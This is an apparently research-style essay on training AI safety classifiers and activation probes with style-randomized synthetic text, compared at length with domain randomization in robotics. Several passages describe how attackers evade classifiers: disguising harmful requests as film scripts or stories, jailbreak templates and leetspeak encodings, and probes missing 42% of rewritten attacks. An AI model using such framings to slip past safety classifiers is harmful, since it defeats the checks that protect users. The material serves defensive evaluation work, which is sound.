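# Does randomizing the style of synthetic text close the gap to real adversarial traffic?

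## Synthetic training text, real traffic and the gap between them

A safety classifier is a model that labels prompts, replies or whole conversations as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to block harmful exchanges or flag them for closer inspection. Some are language models themselves. Others are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations of the chatbot's language model (the numbers it computes on its way to an answer) instead of the text. Both kinds learn from labelled examples, which developers commonly ask another language model to write.

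Domain randomization is a method from robotics for a similar problem. Training a physical robot is slow and expensive, so engineers train in a simulator, vary its appearance or physics at random, and hope that the real world will look like one more variation. Developers do something close to this when they vary the tone, language and format of synthetic training text. *FSPO* (2025), which adapts chatbots to individual users, cites domain randomization as the inspiration for its synthetic preference data, which is meant to carry over to real people. Safety classifiers are a harder case because some users are trying to evade them.

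### Why developers train on machine-written text

Real traffic, the conversations that a deployed system receives, is nearly all harmless. A developer with a million logged conversations might have a hundred attacks to train on, and would first have to find them, which is what the classifier is supposed to do. Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarcest for the concepts people most want to monitor, so training data for probes is almost always synthetic.

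The harms that developers need to detect also change. A company may decide this month that it needs to catch a type of fraud nobody had thought about last month. Probes add more work because each one reads the activations of a particular model. Wu and Wei (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that developers must retrain the probe, with new labels, whenever they release a new model or take on a new area of harm. Generated text makes all this much faster. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the training examples from a list of plain-language rules, so developers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and running the generator again.

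Instead of training a classifier, developers can give a capable model the written policy and ask it to judge each message. OpenAI offers a model for this purpose, and *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where harms are still emerging or where developers lack the samples to train a good classifier for each risk. But the accompanying technical report, *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, and that reasoning from the policy takes time and compute. Developers therefore still need labelled text, and whether generated text is good enough is an open question.

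### The simulator and its random parameters

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes a physics simulator as a generative model with adjustable domain parameters, written $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients, time delays and surface colours. Even when engineers have measured all of these precisely, the simulator remains an approximation. A learning algorithm can exploit the simulator's errors, so a robot can perform well in simulation without performing well in reality.

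Domain randomization, in the short definition of He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trains on perturbed simulators so that the model tolerates the variation. Muratore and colleagues write the objective as an average. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected total reward that a control policy with parameters $\theta$ collects in a world with domain parameters $\xi$. Ordinary training fixes $\xi$ at a best guess and maximizes $J(\theta,\xi)$. Randomized training draws $\xi$ afresh from a distribution $p(\xi)$, again and again, and maximizes

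$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big].$$

A classifier collects no reward, so the nearer relative is the version with labels and a loss. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to find an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image they drew new textures for the table, the floor and every object, a new number of lights in new places, a slightly different camera position, and up to ten distracting objects. They made no attempt at realism; the textures were flat colours, gradients and checker patterns. If $y$ is the true position of the object and $R$ is the renderer that turns a position and a set of domain parameters into a picture, the network $f_\theta$ minimizes

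$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\Big[\big\lVert f_\theta(R(y,\xi))-y\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The label $y$ needs no manual annotation, because the program that drew the image also placed the object. The random textures carry no information about $y$, so the model can lower its loss only by using image features that depend on the object's location. Tobin and colleagues hypothesized that, with enough variability in simulation, a model will work in the real world with no further training. Their model located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

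Whether the randomization is wide enough depends on the support of the training distribution, meaning the set of cases it can produce with non-zero probability. The designer decides what goes into that set. Tobin and colleagues varied textures widely, but they kept the height of the table fixed and moved the camera only within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm around roughly the right spot. They could keep the camera's range this narrow because they knew where the real camera would be.

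### The same objective for text

For text, a language model takes the renderer's place. Call it the generator $G$. The developer chooses some content $c$, for instance a request for help with counterfeiting money, which has a label $y(c)$, harmful or harmless. The developer also draws a style $s$ at random. Style is how a message is worded: its tone, register, language, spelling and format, as opposed to what it asks for. The generator writes the message $G(c,s)$, and the classifier has to recover the label of the content whatever the style. With $q$ as the distribution over contents and $\ell$ as a penalty for wrong answers, training minimizes

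$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s)}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(G(c,s)),\,y(c)\big)\Big].$$

Some published recipes follow this form almost literally. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, wanted a probe that notices when a conversation could have serious consequences. When they simply asked GPT-4o for examples, it produced text that leaned on a few telltale words. So they had it invent situations first, and then word each situation in varying tones, lengths, languages and styles. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, go a step further and give the generator separate slots for the class, the topic, the style and the conversation so far. Their styles include formal questions, bare keywords, commands, slang and aggressive demands.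 (Their classifier sorts the requests that people make of booking and travel systems, so there is no safety label and no adversary.)

Randomizing style might help for the same reason as randomizing textures. Suppose a generator tends to write harmful requests in terse lower case and harmless ones in polite full sentences. A classifier can then score perfectly in training by detecting politeness, but it will also flag harmless requests written tersely, such as a teenager's hurried homework question. Choosing the style independently of the content removes this correlation from the training data. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues believe this is why varying style helped their classifiers more than varying topic did, but they did not test that explanation separately.

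The analogy is weaker for text because a renderer cannot accidentally move the object while repainting the table, but a language model can change what a message asks for while changing its wording. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues used a second language model to check whether each generated turn kept its intended meaning, and discarded 2,451 of 36,188 turns (7%) in one dataset and 5,743 of 63,945 (9%) in the other. The same risk applies to any transformation, meaning an automatic rewrite of a finished example, such as a translation or paraphrase, that should leave its label unchanged.

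The analogy with physical simulation is also strained because a style instruction is less exact than a physical parameter. An engineer who sets a friction coefficient to 0.4 gets 0.4, but a developer who asks for "colloquial" text gets whatever the generator produces under that instruction, which may be a narrow and rather odd version of how people talk. The training distribution therefore covers only the messages the generator actually writes, and a long list of styles does not guarantee that those messages vary widely.

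### Style, content and attack structure

The text objective has two inputs, content and style, but attacks need a third. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) model a prompt as $X=\mathcal{S}(G,F)$, where the goal $G$ is what the user wants and the framing $F$ is how the user presents it. They describe a large class of attacks as keeping a harmful goal and changing only the framing. But "framing" covers both a change of tone and an elaborate disguise, and a method that randomizes tone may do nothing about disguises. It helps to divide framing into style and attack structure. Attack structure is how someone arranges or hides a harmful request within a conversation, independent of its wording. The generator is then $x=G(c,a,s)$, where $G$ now denotes the generator and its inputs are content $c$, attack structure $a$ and style $s$.

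One goal in Farzam and colleagues' data is to get a guide to cheating in online exams. Putting the request into slang or Portuguese changes only its style. Asking how to revise for the exam instead changes the content, and the label with it. Asking for a film script in which a character cheats and explains each step gives the request a new attack structure. It is still as harmful as before, and its author can word it formally or casually.

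Wu and Wei built datasets that separate a request's content from its presentation unusually cleanly. They wrote pairs of requests that share almost every word, such as one for a printer that turns out passable "twenty pound notes" and another for a printer that turns out passable "stage money". They then put both requests in the same wrapper, drawn from four encodings and 257 public templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts that push a model into ignoring its safety training. Within a pair, only the content determines the label, so a harmless request inside a jailbreak template is still labeled harmless.

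The line between style and attack structure is not always clear. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, is one of the four encodings, but some people also write that way for fun. It makes sense to count it as style when the request stays easy to read, and as attack structure when its purpose is to hide the request.

### The hypothesis and the two gaps

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. The reality gap never closes because no simulator is perfect, but a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. Similarly, generated messages can be recognizably artificial and still train a good classifier. The important measure for text is therefore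 the transfer gap, the drop in a classifier's performance between synthetic text and real traffic.

For a classifier, performance involves two kinds of error. A classifier gives each message a score $f(x)$, and the developer picks a threshold $\tau$ and flags every message that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. At a fixed threshold, the transfer gap splits into

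$$\Delta_{\text{alarm}}=\text{FPR}_{\text{real}}-\text{FPR}_{\text{synthetic}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{miss}}=\text{TPR}_{\text{synthetic}}-\text{TPR}_{\text{real}}.$$

A positive $\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$ means extra false alarms on ordinary traffic. A positive $\Delta_{\text{miss}}$ means extra missed attacks.

The hypothesis is that a classifier trained only on generated text, with its threshold also set on generated text, will have both $\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{miss}}$ close to zero if the generator's distribution over styles, $p(s)$, is wide enough. Only $p(s)$ is widened, while the generator's distributions over content and attack structure stay fixed.

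This claim is deliberately strong. It is most valuable in the situation Checkervarty singles out, where the developer knows which concept to monitor but nothing about the traffic to come. It is also narrower than what many developers do in practice. Sharma and colleagues, for example, vary jailbreaking techniques as well as languages and paraphrases, so good results from their system cannot be credited to style alone. A small gap also doesn't prove that a classifier is good, because one that misses half of the synthetic attacks and half of the real ones has no transfer gap for misses.

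The two gaps can differ in size because different people produce them. Ordinary users don't write with the classifier in mind, and they cause false alarms when they send something innocent that the generator never wrote, perhaps a whole kind of conversation, such as a medical dialogue or the trace of a program calling tools. Attackers choose messages that get past the classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports the two errors separately on every test set. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks, but it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The training data included real user traffic, so these results don't test the style hypothesis, but they do show that a probe with few false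 alarms can still miss many attacks.

### Thresholds, AUROC and rare attacks

Researchers often summarize a classifier's performance with AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing probes, and Wu and Wei define a probe's error as $1-\text{AUROC}$. But it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no company would use. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 43% of the high-stakes cases. If every real message scored slightly higher than its synthetic counterpart, AUROC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change, but a threshold chosen on synthetic text would produce many more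 false alarms.

How serious a problem false alarms are depends on how rare attacks are. If one million conversations contain 100 attacks, a classifier that detects 95% of attacks catches 95 and misses five. The other 999,900 conversations are harmless, and any false alarms come from them.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
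| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |

Even in the better case, fewer than one flag in ten is an attack. The share in the last column is the precision. With $\pi$ for the fraction of conversations that are attacks, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give it as

$$\text{Precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

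With $\pi$ at one in ten thousand, precision depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Perfect detection would raise the precision in the second row only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of all flags to be real attacks, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0095%, or one false alarm in every 10,500 harmless conversations.

The rates in the table are realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, a rate that would produce 500 flags in the million conversations above. Kramár and colleagues also gave priority to ordinary traffic when choosing their threshold, weighting the error rate on it ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

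Most of this doesn't show up in standard test sets. Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items. In their own experiments, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879 raised twelve false alerts for every true one when attacks were 2% of sessions, which is still two hundred times the rate in the example above. Test sets can also be too small to compare low false-positive rates. Checkervarty's largest test suite has 4,408 conversations, half of them negatives, so a probe with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise about two false alarms on the whole suite. A probe with twice that rate would raise about four, and chance alone could easily account for the difference.

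## Robotics: where randomizing appearance was enough

Domain randomization has its best record in robot vision, where simulated images look unrealistic but the objects in them are in the right places. These successes are the main reason to hope that varying the style of synthetic text could also work. How strongly they support that hope depends on what the researchers varied and how much of the result came from that variation.

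### Finding an object from simulated pictures

Tobin and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of eight plain shapes, such as a cone, a cube and a cylinder. Each detector was a modified version of VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network. Besides the textures, lights, camera positions and distractors described above, they randomized the look of the robot and the background, the camera's angle and field of view, and the noise in the image.

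Pretraining the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, helped mainly when there were few rendered pictures. With enough rendered pictures, detectors that started from random weights did nearly as well, and for some objects they did best. The researchers had expected pretraining to be necessary and used it in most experiments.

The test set was 480 webcam photographs of the real shapes, some alone on the table, some among distractors and some partly hidden. Nobody controlled the lighting or removed the tape and wires from the floor. The average error was about 1.5 cm, at least three times the 0.3 to 0.5 cm error on simulated pictures. Randomization left a transfer gap of about a centimetre, but a robot using two of the detectors still picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials, many of them in heavy clutter.

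Tobin and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. With 10,000 training pictures, accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 different combinations of textures and lighting. The other ablations gave these average errors on real photographs, in centimetres:

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
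| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Fixed camera | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The last row is the most informative. A detector trained without distractors was almost as good as the full method when the object stood alone, but four times worse when other objects were present. Testing only on isolated objects would therefore have made training with distractors seem unnecessary.

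### Seven tasks on a real arm

Locating an object is easier than manipulating it, because a moving robot has to act on one image after another and its mistakes add up. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) trained control policies for a robot arm on seven tasks, including stacking cubes, sweeping up bits of foam and straightening a rope. Each policy learned by imitating 2,000 to 4,000 simulated demonstrations of its task, then attempted the task 20 times on the real arm.

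Policies trained with ordinary image augmentation, which changes the brightness, contrast or colour balance of the whole finished picture or shifts it by a few pixels, failed every time. Adding random textures for the robot, table, walls and floor raised the average across the seven tasks to 11.3 successes in 20 attempts. Adding random lighting and small changes to the objects' colours raised it to 14.0. Garcia and colleagues report an average of 18.6 after also adding small random changes to the camera's position and angle, but their scores for the individual tasks average 17.9.

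When lighting and object colour were added to the randomization, one task rose from 11 successes to 13 and another fell from 16 to 15. With only 20 attempts per task, changes of that size could be luck. The jump from no successes in 140 attempts to 79 is too large to be luck.

The robot trials added random lighting and object colours together, so they can't show which of the two helped. Another test in the same study suggests it was mostly colour. The researchers trained a network to locate three coloured cubes and measured its error on 250 real photographs. Random textures cut the error from 7.55 cm to 2.52 cm. Adding random lighting left it nearly unchanged at 2.66 cm, and then adding colour changes reduced it to 1.62 cm.

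Garcia and colleagues also used the photographs, through the cube test, to choose how widely to vary each property. The policies behind the results above trained only on simulated demonstrations, but the researchers had used labelled real pictures to find which ranges worked. Under the style hypothesis, the developer has no labelled real examples to guide that choice.

Still, real training data can be narrower than simulated data. For the stacking task, Garcia and colleagues also trained a policy on 150 demonstrations with the real arm, which took about four and a half hours to collect. Both policies stacked the cubes 20 times out of 20 in the usual setting. When the researchers put a patterned cloth on the table, the simulator-trained policy still succeeded 20 times, while the policy trained on real demonstrations, which had all come from one table, succeeded once.

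### Why appearance is the easy case

The label in these tasks doesn't depend on what the researchers randomized. Suppose a picture shows a geometry $g$, meaning where things are and what shape they have, and a texture $t$. With a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction of the position $y$ is its average given everything in the picture. If the renderer draws the texture independently of the geometry and the position, then

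$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid g,t]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid g],$$

and the best detector ignores texture. If every training picture has the same texture $t_0$, training only determines what the network does at $t_0$. Its response to wood grain or a patterned cloth could be anything.

This argument fails where appearance is part of the task. Tobin and colleagues could give their objects any colour because each detector recognized its object by shape. Garcia and colleagues needed a robot that could tell a red cube from a green one, so they kept the objects' textures fixed and changed their colours only slightly. Larger colour changes worsened performance on the cube test because the network began to confuse the cubes.

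New textures also cost almost nothing, and because repainting a surface doesn't move the object, the label stays exact however strange the picture becomes.

The geometry of the task has to be right already, and this condition is less obvious because early experiments took care of it in advance, as Tobin and colleagues did with the table and the camera. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, show how much this matters. They trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on simulated demonstrations of five tasks. They randomized one property at a time and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots across the whole study. Averaging their five tasks gives these success rates:

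| Randomized in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractors | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Background textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Each of the two spatial properties helped more than any of the three visual ones. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation ties the model's visual input more closely to the robot's movements. An arm that misjudges the height of a cup will miss it whatever the table looks like. Textures were still useful when the spatial properties varied too. Randomizing textures, camera position and table height together gave an average of 34%, compared with less than 27% for the better of the two spatial properties alone. Even with everything randomized, the robot failed more often than it succeeded.

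Randomizing lighting did little for Jin and colleagues, but it produced nearly all the improvement in *VLK* (2026), which trained a humanoid robot to walk using its own camera. In a simulated test with altered lighting and camera settings, the robot succeeded 41% of the time without visual randomization, 48% with random camera settings, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. The two studies used different tasks and tests, and how an experiment ranks properties depends partly on what its test changes, as it did with the distractors on Tobin's table.

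### Realism, range or variety of content

A randomized simulator can differ from a plain one in several ways at once. Its pictures may look more like photographs, vary more in appearance, or show more kinds of things. For text, the equivalents would be more natural messages, more styles, and more kinds of requests and conversations.

Tobin's flat colours and checker patterns already showed that realism isn't essential. Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tested this on a harder task in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, detecting cars in real street photographs. Their training pictures showed 36 car models in random textures, pasted over unrelated photographs and surrounded by floating shapes. They compared these with Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset that imitates the streets in the test photographs. The crude pictures gave higher average precision with two of the three detectors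 (71.5 against 64.6 and 46.3 against 36.1), but slightly lower with the third and strongest (78.1 against 79.7). However, there were 100,000 crude pictures and only 2,500 realistic ones, so quantity may explain some of the advantage.

When the number of pictures stays the same, better rendering helps a good deal. In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) trained networks to estimate the position and orientation of simple objects, using 30,000 pictures at each of eight levels of rendering quality. From the lowest level to the highest, the sideways position error on real photographs fell from 4.37 cm to 0.53 cm. Most of that improvement came from switching on directional lights, which brought the error down to 1.44 cm. They credit better shadows for the next large improvement, from 1.40 cm to 0.83 cm. Shading and shadows, unlike random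 textures, depend on an object's shape and position, so a network can use them to find the object, but only if the simulator renders them roughly correctly. Further realism seems to matter less. Jin and colleagues also found that more realistic rendering improved real-world success, but the gain from their medium setting to their highest was marginal.

Widening the range of visual variation also has diminishing returns. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors and compared several amounts of variation on unseen doors, apparently in simulation. With no variation, the robot opened 5% to 20% of the doors, depending on the type. Random solid colours and lighting raised this to between 66% and 70%. Using a tenth of the available realistic textures gave about 78%, and using all of them gave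 81% to 86%. Most of the benefit came from varying colour and light, and ten times as many textures added only a few points. The gain from replacing solid colours with textures could come from either realism or range, since realistic materials also vary in more ways. The same ambiguity applies to Garcia and colleagues' finding that 1,203 realistic textures did better than computer-generated patterns.

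The evidence on content comes from a second experiment, in which Alghonaim and Johns photographed their objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, next to things absent from training such as a cup, a book and a candle. For estimating position, random distractors in training helped more than random textures, and both together worked best. Pasting in ImageNet photographs as backgrounds was among the worst options, even though those photographs are real and extremely varied. Perhaps a network learns little about the clutter around an object from a flat photograph behind it. Even the best networks missed the target when a distractor had the same colour.

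The network in *Domain randomization for neural network classification* (Valtchev and Wu, 2021) is the closest match to a text classifier, because it had to choose a category. Valtchev and Wu trained it to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 rendered pictures of each, made from 10 cat models and 28 dog models. The pictures varied in pose, lighting, sky, surrounding textures and objects that blocked the view. The network was about 86% accurate on real photographs, compared with 97.5% for the same network trained on photographs. They then removed one kind of variation at a time. Fixing the sky or the surrounding textures made little difference, but using only one cat model and one dog model lowered accuracy by nearly 16 percentage points.

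A network that has seen only one dog can learn to recognize that dog, but varying the lighting won't teach it what other breeds look like. Varying the tone of a few harmful requests has the same limitation. The comparison slightly understates the value of varied lighting, since going from 38 animals to two is a drastic cut. But it shows that a simulator can randomize many properties and still omit the one that defines the category.

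More variation sometimes lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose about three points, to 88%, when Valtchev and Wu removed the blocking objects and left the animals in their default upright pose. They suspect that odd poses and obstructions hid useful features, and that people mostly photograph their pets standing still and in full view. Giving the animals random textures, such as wood, also lowered accuracy slightly. Some of this variation was irrelevant to the real photographs, and some removed information about the label.

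Valtchev and Wu's randomized network also did nearly 20 points worse than the one trained on photographs on cartoons, which were new to both networks. They nevertheless conclude that randomized training generalizes better on average. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the randomized network's includes real photographs as unfamiliar images, while the other network's includes rendered pictures instead.

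### What roboticists rely on now

Roboticists still use visual randomization regularly, though increasingly alongside other methods. He and Xu, whose survey covers work up to November 2026, treat it as a source of robustness that engineers can combine with more accurate simulators and with policies that adapt after deployment. For appearance, they describe a move towards reconstructing real scenes inside the simulator. One system, SplatSim, builds its pictures from scans of the real scene. Policies trained in it succeeded 86.25% of the time on real robots, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. *RoboRender* (2026) replaces random textures with photorealistic generated video, on the grounds that standard randomization produces incoherent pictures that still don't match real materials and light.

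The survey's broader finding is that training data helps most when it varies in the ways the target does, and that this variation matters more than volume alone. He and Xu present this as a pattern in a selected group of papers, with the best support in simulation-to-reality transfer and manipulation. Most of the experiments behind it are well controlled but do little to rule out chance. Of the 43 simulation-to-reality claims that the survey grades, 34 rest on a comparison that isolates the transferred ingredient, but only three of those also report how much the results varied between trials or runs.

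Real data still helps even where randomization works. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports substantial gains from adding even a small number of real images to a synthetic set, possibly because the real images correct a detector that has learned to rely on quirks of the renderer. In Garcia and colleagues' cube test, the best network trained only on simulated pictures had an error of 0.48 cm. Further training on 750 real photographs reduced the error to 0.14 cm.

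## Robotics: where randomizing physics failed, and what repaired it

A detector can learn to ignore textures, but a control policy can't ignore mass, friction or motor delay, because they affect what each movement does. The policy has to choose movements that work across the full range of conditions, or infer which conditions it is in and adjust. Randomizing physics has produced some of the most impressive results in robotics, but also some failures, several of which trace back to things the simulator left out.

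### A quadruped that fell over

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, used reinforcement learning in the Bullet physics simulator to train the Minitaur, a four-legged robot with two motors per leg, to trot and gallop. With the standard simulator, training produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. Bullet modeled the motors and the timing inaccurately.

Bullet's built-in motor control computes whatever force satisfies its target at the end of each time step, so a simulated joint stays steady even under aggressive settings. The real controller reacts to the joint's current angle and speed, and the same settings can make the joint oscillate. Tan and colleagues replaced the built-in version with the equations of an ideal electric motor,

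$$\tau=K_t I,\qquad I=\frac{V-K_t\dot q}{R},$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $I$ the current, $V$ the supplied voltage, $\dot q$ the speed of the joint, $R$ the resistance and $K_t$ a constant of the motor. This was still wrong. The real robot often sank down or couldn't lift its feet, because the torque of a real motor levels off as the current rises. They replaced the straight line between current and torque with a bent one.

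The simulator's other fault was timing. In Bullet, commands take effect and sensors report back instantly, but on the real robot the walking controller's delay was typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. The researchers stored past sensor readings in the simulator and gave the policy readings delayed by the same amount. With both corrections, the policy learned to gallop in simulation, and the gallop worked on the real robot at 1.18 metres per second, compared with 1.34 in simulation.

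To find out which repairs mattered, they trained 100 trotting controllers under each of several conditions, picked the three that scored best in simulation, and ran each one three times on the robot. Controllers from the standard simulator did well in simulation but poorly on the robot, even with random pushes added during training. Controllers from the corrected simulator, also trained with pushes, performed about as well on the robot as in simulation. Correcting only the motors or only the delay was not enough.

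According to He and Xu, this work shows that randomized dynamics alone were insufficient. That reading is fair but slightly indirect. The comparison used shoves of 130 to 220 newtons every 1.2 seconds and did not randomize masses or friction. Tan and colleagues found that the two methods had similar effects and reported them together in their later tests.

Randomization helped once the simulator was accurate. It worked best with a policy that received only four inputs, the robot's tilt and rate of tilt in two directions. With that combination, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs. Policies that also received the eight motor angles scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues think that with more inputs, the real robot is more likely to produce a combination of readings that training didn't cover.

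### An uncertain parameter and a missing mechanism

A simulator can be described as a function $f$ that takes a state $s$, an action $a$ and domain parameters $\xi$ and returns the next state, and the real world as another function $g(s,a)$. If some unknown setting $\xi^*$ makes $f(s,a,\xi^*)=g(s,a)$ for every state and action, the engineer is only uncertain about the parameters, and a wide enough distribution $p(\xi)$ will include $\xi^*$. If no such setting exists, the simulator lacks a mechanism, and widening $p(\xi)$ only produces more simulated worlds without that mechanism.

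A small invented example shows what can go wrong. A controller has to bring a joint to a target angle. At each step it measures the error $e_t$ and commands a correction of $k e_t$, and the motor delivers $m$ times the command. In a simulator with no delay,

$$e_{t+1}=(1-mk)\,e_t .$$

If $m=1$, the best gain is $k=1$, which removes the error in one step. An engineer who is unsure of the motor's strength might draw $m$ uniformly between 0.8 and 1.2. The gain that minimizes the expected squared error is then $k=\mathbb{E}[m]/\mathbb{E}[m^2]\approx 0.99$.

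Suppose the real motor has exactly the expected strength, but the real sensor is one step late. The joint now follows

$$e_{t+1}=e_t-k\,e_{t-1}.$$

With $k=1$ it swings back and forth around its target forever. With $k=0.99$ the swing shrinks by less than 1% per step. The randomization produced a useless controller even though it covered the motor's true strength. If the engineer adds the delay to the simulator, the best gain falls to 0.25, which roughly halves the error each step.

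Drawing $m$ from the much wider range of 0 to 2 would reduce the gain to 0.75, and the swing would then shrink by about 13% per step. Extreme randomization of the wrong parameter can therefore provide some tolerance of a missing mechanism, but less than modelling the mechanism does. The lower gain also has a drawback on a joint with no delay and a motor of normal strength, where it leaves a quarter of the error after the first step and the original gain left none.

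Adding a missing mechanism to a simulator also provides a new parameter to randomize. After Tan and colleagues added a delay to theirs, they could randomize it between 0 and 40 milliseconds.

### A robot hand that turns a block

OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand is the best-known success of randomized physics, but it too depended on more than randomizing uncertain parameters. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm to a series of requested orientations. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations.

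They drew new physical properties for each training episode. The masses of the block and the hand's parts ranged from 50% to 150% of their measured or estimated values, friction from 70% to 130%, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times its starting value. They also added rough versions of effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the motors, delayed commands, tracking markers that briefly disappear, and small random forces on the block. They withheld the readings of some real sensors from the policy. The fingertip sensors, for example, respond to air pressure and temperature as well as touch, and the researchers saw no good way to simulate that.

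They then trained policies with one group of variations left out, and ran ten trials of each on the real hand:

| Left out of training | Median rotations | Mean rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 |
| Sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Random physical properties | 2 | 3.5 |
| Effects the simulator lacked | 2 | 3.5 |
| Everything | 0 | 1.1 |

Leaving out the effects that the simulator originally lacked hurt performance as much as not randomizing the physical properties. Trials of the five policies alternated on the same robot, so hardware changes can't explain the differences.

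Even the full method left a large transfer gap. With the block, the median was 50 rotations in simulation, the most a trial allowed, and 13 on the real hand. Individual trials on the real hand ranged from 1 to 50. The real hand achieved a median of five rotations with an eight-sided prism and only a few in a row with a ball. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the ball may have done poorly because they hadn't randomized anything related to rolling, or because a ball is more sensitive to details missing from the simulated hand, such as screw holes. The block's edge sometimes caught in one of those holes.

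### Widening the ranges automatically

Someone had to choose those ranges by hand, with repeated checks on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) introduced automatic domain randomization, which automates the choice. Training starts in a single simulated world set to values measured on the real robot, so the range $[\phi_i^L,\phi_i^H]$ of each parameter $\xi_i$ has zero width at first.

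From time to time the program fixes one parameter at one end of its range, draws the others as usual, and counts how many goals the policy achieves. After 240 such results, it takes the average. If the average is at least 20 goals, the program moves that end of the range outward by a small step. If the average is 10 or fewer, it moves that end back inward.

On the block task, Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with the old hand-chosen ranges and another with ranges set automatically. Both trained for two weeks with the same computing power and settings. On the real hand, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 rotations and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The hand-chosen ranges had done much better a year earlier, when the team had tuned them to that year's hardware. The original 2018 policy also did worse on the modified robot, where its average fell from 18.8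 rotations to 4.0.

Solving a Rubik's Cube was much harder. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to carry out the moves with one hand. A full scramble took 43 successful moves, counting both turns of a face and flips of the whole cube. The researchers started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is equally difficult. Each policy had ten trials:

| Training | Average moves | Reached half a scramble | Completed the scramble |
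|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Same policy, cube tracked by cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

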